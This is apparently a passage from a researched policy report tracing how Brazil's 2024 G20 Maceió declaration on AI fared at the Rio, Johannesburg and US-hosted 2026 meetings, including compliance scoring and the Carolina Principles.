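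Business came closer to getting what it wanted. In *Inteligência Artificial em benefício da humanidade* (2024), the business group B20 Brasil asked for risk-based frameworks that favour innovation and work across borders. It also wanted better connectivity, training for workers and a trusted free flow of data between countries. All of this appears somewhere in the declaration or its annexes, and the ministers used their strongest verb for risk-based, innovation-friendly policy. This does not prove that the lobbying worked, since the G20 leaders had already promised a "pro-innovation" approach in 2023.

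The ministers did not adopt everything on B20's list either. On transparency, B20 Brasil proposed voluntary codes of conduct and a centre for AI ethics, while the São Luís groups wanted compulsory disclosure. The AI chapter includes none of these. B20 also differed from the unions on work. It asked for labour policies that raise productivity and improve work-life balance, and did not mention collective bargaining.

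### How people judged the agreement

UNESCO praised the declaration for "significant progress" on ethical AI governance and said it was proud of the outcome. It had worked on Annex 4, and the ministers had reaffirmed its Recommendation. But its press release slightly overstated the result by saying that the ministers had also reaffirmed the Recommendation's "methodologies", including the readiness assessment. The declaration mentions only the Recommendation itself, and the ministers did not endorse the Toolkit that Brazil had based on that assessment.

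Summing up for the Associated Press, Mielli said the richest countries should work together to reduce the global asymmetry in AI development. The ministers asked only for cooperation in general and gave rich countries no special responsibility. Germany's praise is perhaps better evidence that Brazil had persuaded others, since Germany neither led the work nor was among the countries it was meant to help. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, called the declaration an important step towards a global understanding on regulating AI, according to heise online's *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*. The German government also supported Brazil's initiative to promote the use of AI in the Global South.

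Others expect less from the G20. In *Inovação Tecnológica no G20*, Martins and Menezes (2025) examined the Brazilian presidency's work on health and financial inclusion and concluded that the members differ so much that they often end up with vague commitments. They did not study the AI chapter, but that description fits it too, since the ministers were clearer about the problem than about who should address it. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung, a German political foundation that helped organise the June conference in São Luís, published *The artificial intelligence race and the first international treaty on AI* (2024), which suggests that a binding global agreement may be too ambitious for the G20.

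Brazil had not tried to negotiate one. Mielli told the Associated Press that she hoped the leaders would refer to the ministers' work in their November declaration, and that South Africa would continue it.

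## What became of the Maceió texts at the leaders' summit and afterwards?

Two months after Maceió, G20 leaders (2024) adopted an 85-paragraph declaration in Rio de Janeiro, with a three-paragraph chapter on AI. They kept the ministers' broad aims but left out Annex 4 and almost everything about the resources a country needs to build AI. Some of this returned in 2025 under South Africa's presidency, in a text that the United States did not join. The United States took over the presidency a few days later and turned the G20's AI work towards adoption, skills and lighter regulation.

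### What the leaders kept

The leaders dealt with the wars in Ukraine and Gaza in a few paragraphs that do not name Russia, so they could issue a joint declaration. Despite Mielli's hopes, they did not name the Maceió declaration, although they endorsed other 2024 documents by name, including a ministerial declaration on taxation and a set of principles on energy.

| Point in the Maceió declaration | What the leaders wrote in Rio |
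|---|---|
| Annex 4 and the Toolkit | Nothing |
| Risk-based AI policy | A "pro-innovation" approach that limits risks |
| Data, computing power and open-source technology for developing countries | "Capacity building for developing countries" |
| AI that reflects varied languages and cultures | Nothing, though "biases" are in a list of issues to address |
| The 2019 AI principles and UNESCO's Recommendation | Both reaffirmed |
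| Auditable AI with human oversight in online information | "Appropriate human oversight", listed as an issue for all AI |
| Transparency and responsibility of digital platforms | Almost the same words, with a stronger verb |

Paragraph 77, the main one on AI, draws at least as much on the leaders' 2023 summit in New Delhi as on Maceió. Its "pro-innovation" approach and its promise of more talks on international governance both come from New Delhi. In Rio, the leaders wanted those talks to include the voices of developing countries. They also acknowledged "growing digital divides" but did not repeat the ministers' warning that AI could widen them.

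The leaders' declaration may have left out the detail because it had to summarize the work of many groups. But welcoming Annex 4, as the ministers had done, would have taken only one sentence.

The leaders took up Brazil's concern about inequality more fully outside the AI chapter. In paragraph 29, they committed to using digital technologies to reduce inequalities, while the ministers had only recognised the AI divide. In paragraph 30, on research, the leaders acknowledged global "asymmetries in the access and production" of science and technology. This is the closest they came to Brazil's argument that poorer countries should make technology as well as use it, though the paragraph is not specifically about AI.

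### Workers, artists and platforms

The leaders devoted much of paragraph 78 to workers, whom the ministers' AI chapter had not mentioned. They acknowledged that AI creates opportunities as well as risks for workers' rights and well-being, and encouraged companies to consult their staff when introducing digital technology. They also welcomed the G20 labour ministers' decision to establish guidelines for using AI safely at work.

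In *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the presidency's website, the University of São Paulo researcher Blanchet (2024) credited this passage partly to the labour group L20, which had proposed such guidelines. That is plausible, but Blanchet cited no drafts that would show it. Blanchet also overstated the outcome, writing that the leaders recognised that collective negotiation must guide the use of AI at work. The leaders wrote of "social dialogue and other forms of consultation", and supported collective bargaining only in a general paragraph on jobs. A year later, they did not mention the guidelines in their AI chapter.

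In a paragraph on culture, the leaders also called for more international discussion of how AI affects copyright holders. The digital ministers had only asked for respect for intellectual property.

The leaders followed the Maceió text most closely on disinformation. Paragraph 29 of their declaration repeats the ministers' description of how platforms and AI have changed the "speed, scale and reach" of false information and hate speech. On transparency, the leaders changed the ministers' "seek to work with platforms" to "will work". They cut a remark that economic incentives make the problem worse, which had pointed to the platforms' business model. They also left out the term "information integrity", although the G20 website had presented its inclusion in the ministers' text as a first.

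### The United Nations

In Maceió, the ministers had also acknowledged two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, which came from the United States and China. They had mentioned the Global Digital Compact and the report of the UN's advisory body on AI, which came out later in September 2024. Both proposed an international scientific panel on AI, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). The São Luís groups had also wanted such a panel.

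The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Its job is to summarise research for governments, not to make rules. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every UN member, which comes closer to President Lula's demand than anything the G20 could offer.

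The G20 probably deserves little credit for this, because the leaders in Rio recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation only in general terms.

### How researchers scored the Rio commitments

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members act on what their leaders promise. Its *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) covers 13 commitments, none of them from the AI chapter. The closest is the sentence on platforms in paragraph 29, where the leaders emphasised "the need for digital platforms' transparency and responsibility", in line with existing policies and laws, and promised to "work with platforms and relevant stakeholders in this regard".

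The researchers looked at what each member did between 20 November 2024 and 5 November 2025. A government scored +1 if it took strong action in meetings with platforms and with other interested groups. It scored 0 for strong action with only one of the two, or for weaker action with both. It scored −1 if it did less or worked against the aim.

| Score | Members |
|---|---|
| +1 | Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Africa, South Korea, United Kingdom, European Union |
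| 0 | Argentina, Italy, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United States, African Union |
| −1 | Mexico |

The average was +0.57, which the report also gives as 79 percent by converting −1 to 0 percent and +1 to 100 percent. A member scoring 0 therefore counts as 50 percent, so the 79 percent is not the share of members that kept the promise. Thirteen of the 21 members, or 62 percent, complied fully.

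The scores measure which governments were active on the subject, but not whether platforms became more transparent, because the criteria cover meetings rather than company disclosures. They also don't establish that the summit caused the activity, since the European Union had passed its Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms, two years before Rio. China and the EU both received the top score, even though they want very different things from platforms.

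Some of the evidence is also only loosely connected to the promise. For Argentina, Wu and Kaur cited a data protection agreement with Ecuador and meetings of a federal council on access to public information, and neither is clearly about platforms.

### South Africa's presidency in 2025

South Africa kept the DEWG and made AI one of its four priorities. It also set up a separate task force on AI, data governance and innovation, as the leaders had anticipated in Rio.

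The digital ministers met in Cape Town on 29 September 2025 but did not issue a joint declaration. South Africa instead published a summary on its own responsibility, the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair’s Statement* (2025), which has less authority than the Maceió text. Members seem to have worked on the wording, since the published version still contains a drafting note from the EU about mismatched annexes.

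The chair's statement includes more from Maceió than the leaders' text from Rio did. It cites the Maceió declaration by name and repeats the ministers' main commitment on AI policy almost word for word. It also restores references to computing facilities, representative data and open-source technology, and adds one to AI models for local languages. UNESCO again prepared a toolkit, this time on reducing inequalities linked to AI use. The list of knowledge partners includes CETIC, apparently the research centre of Brazil's NIC.br. Annex 4 is missing from this statement too, so its only official endorsement in these texts is still from the ministers who adopted it.

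South Africa went further than Brazil in some areas. Its statement supports tools for auditing how AI systems perform in real use and encourages efforts to reduce AI's effect on the environment. It also covers deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and ways for AI companies and platforms to label them.

The leaders met in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November. The United States did not attend, as IISD's *G20 leaders push solidarity, equality, sustainability for inclusive growth* (2025) notes. Those present adopted a declaration by consensus despite American attempts to stop it, according to a news agency report in Free Press Journal's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025).

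In that declaration, the leaders of the G20 (2025) copied much of the Rio paragraph on AI, including its long list of issues to address, but left out UNESCO's Recommendation and the "pro-innovation" approach. They also promised "further discussions" on AI but, unlike in Rio, didn't specify that these would be about international governance. The paragraph is a fair example of the "opaque recycled text" that the Center for Global Development, a think tank, has complained of in G20 statements.

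The passage on Africa is new. The leaders welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. They encouraged access to computing power, training and representative datasets, and supported "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities". "Sovereign" is closer to the "autonomy" of Brazil's Toolkit than to the "empowerment" that the ministers accepted in Maceió. However, the stronger word applies only to Africa, and the money and technical help are to come from voluntary contributions. The United States was absent, which may have made the wording easier to agree on, but no public draft shows that it had opposed the wording.

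South Africa's presidency described the results as building on the development agenda of its predecessors Indonesia, India and Brazil, according to Brasil de Fato's *G20 concludes 2025 summit with unified commitments on climate action* (2025).

The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* described an important shift in Johannesburg, where countries treated AI mainly as a means of development rather than of geopolitical competition. That overstates how new this was, since Turobov found no language of rivalry in earlier G20 texts either. The think tank also warned that the United States risked being left out, but the United States was about to take over the G20 presidency.

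### Brazil's BRICS presidency

Brazil had meanwhile taken the same agenda to BRICS, which it chaired in 2025. At their summit in Rio de Janeiro that July, the BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They wanted the UN at the centre of that governance and defended countries' digital sovereignty and right to development.

Brazil therefore got a leaders' document devoted to AI, which it had not managed in the G20, but BRICS does not include the United States, the EU or Japan. China belongs to both groups, and because it accepted "digital sovereignty" in BRICS, it is a less likely source of the objections to "autonomy" in Maceió.

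### The United States' presidency in 2026

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and promised to return the group to its "core mission" of economic growth. The US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) lists three themes: fewer regulatory burdens, affordable and secure energy, and new technologies. Brookings' *America's G20 opportunity* describes a working group for each theme and a fourth on trade, compared with fifteen groups under Brazil. The DEWG is not one of the four, and the ministers who discussed AI in 2026 did not mention it. The US government seems to have set the DEWG aside, at least under that name.

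President Donald Trump also said that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit, according to New Kerala's *US Launches "New G20" Amid Trump's Sharp Recalibration*. South Africa had done more than any other country to continue Brazil's work on AI.

AI itself became more prominent. Ministers discussed it on 1 and 2 September in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, were due to attend. Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to build new institutions to govern AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

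The US government largely got what it wanted. In their joint statement, G20 ministers created no new body and called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" (G20, 2026). Brazil had also wanted countries to make their own rules, but with more international cooperation, whereas in Chapel Hill sovereignty mainly meant keeping international rules to a minimum.

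The ministers attached *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), under which governments aim to apply existing laws first, write new rules only where those laws leave gaps, and consider what society loses when it adopts a technology late. A Jiji Press report, Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026), presented this as a call to refrain from rules that hinder innovation. That is broadly right, but the principles allow new regulation, and the Maceió ministers had also wanted AI policy to be "innovation-friendly".

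The differences from Maceió are clearer elsewhere:

- **Inequality:** The ministers wanted "all our peoples" to benefit from AI, but did not mention a divide between countries.
- **Ownership of AI:** They left it to consumers and "free market competition" to decide which models succeed. They also wanted to address data localisation rules they considered unnecessary and compulsory technology transfer, both of which a country might use to pursue AI autonomy.
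- **Earlier texts:** They acknowledged the 2019 AI principles, but did not mention the UN, UNESCO's Recommendation or the Maceió declaration.
- **Safety:** The earlier phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" became "secure and trustworthy".
- **Disinformation:** They did not mention it.

Some of Brazil's themes survived in a different form. The Carolina Principles support voluntary capacity building and "domestic technological capabilities". The ministers also wanted governments to measure the results of AI pilots in public services, which could help fill a gap in Brazil's Mapping report. They addressed copyright in more detail than the leaders had in Rio, but left disputes to each country's legal process.

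The G20 (2026) also published nine AI Prosperity Objectives, which address work mainly through training, including apprenticeships, AI education and retraining. Governments would promote "clear communication" about AI in the workplace, a lower standard for employers than the consultation with workers that the leaders had encouraged in Rio.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "all 20 countries" had agreed, as IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported. The statement was made only on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Even so, agreement on technology came more easily than on economic policy. China accepted only part of the finance ministers' statement that week, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

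Under the US presidency, G20 ministers agreed more detailed texts on AI than they had in Maceió, but most of Brazil's development agenda is gone. Several observers think the United States has emptied the G20's agenda, which is only partly true for AI. The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* describes a presidency that has stripped away the group's wider work, and sources made a similar complaint to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*.

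The leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by the president's family. Local experts expect AI to be a major topic, according to *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026). On 4 December, the leaders' declaration was still under negotiation, and a Russian diplomat said members disagreed on several sections (RIA Novosti, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026). *Заключить контакт* (Bazanov and Kostina, 2026) describes a trade dispute in which the United States wants to rewrite the global rules and other members object.
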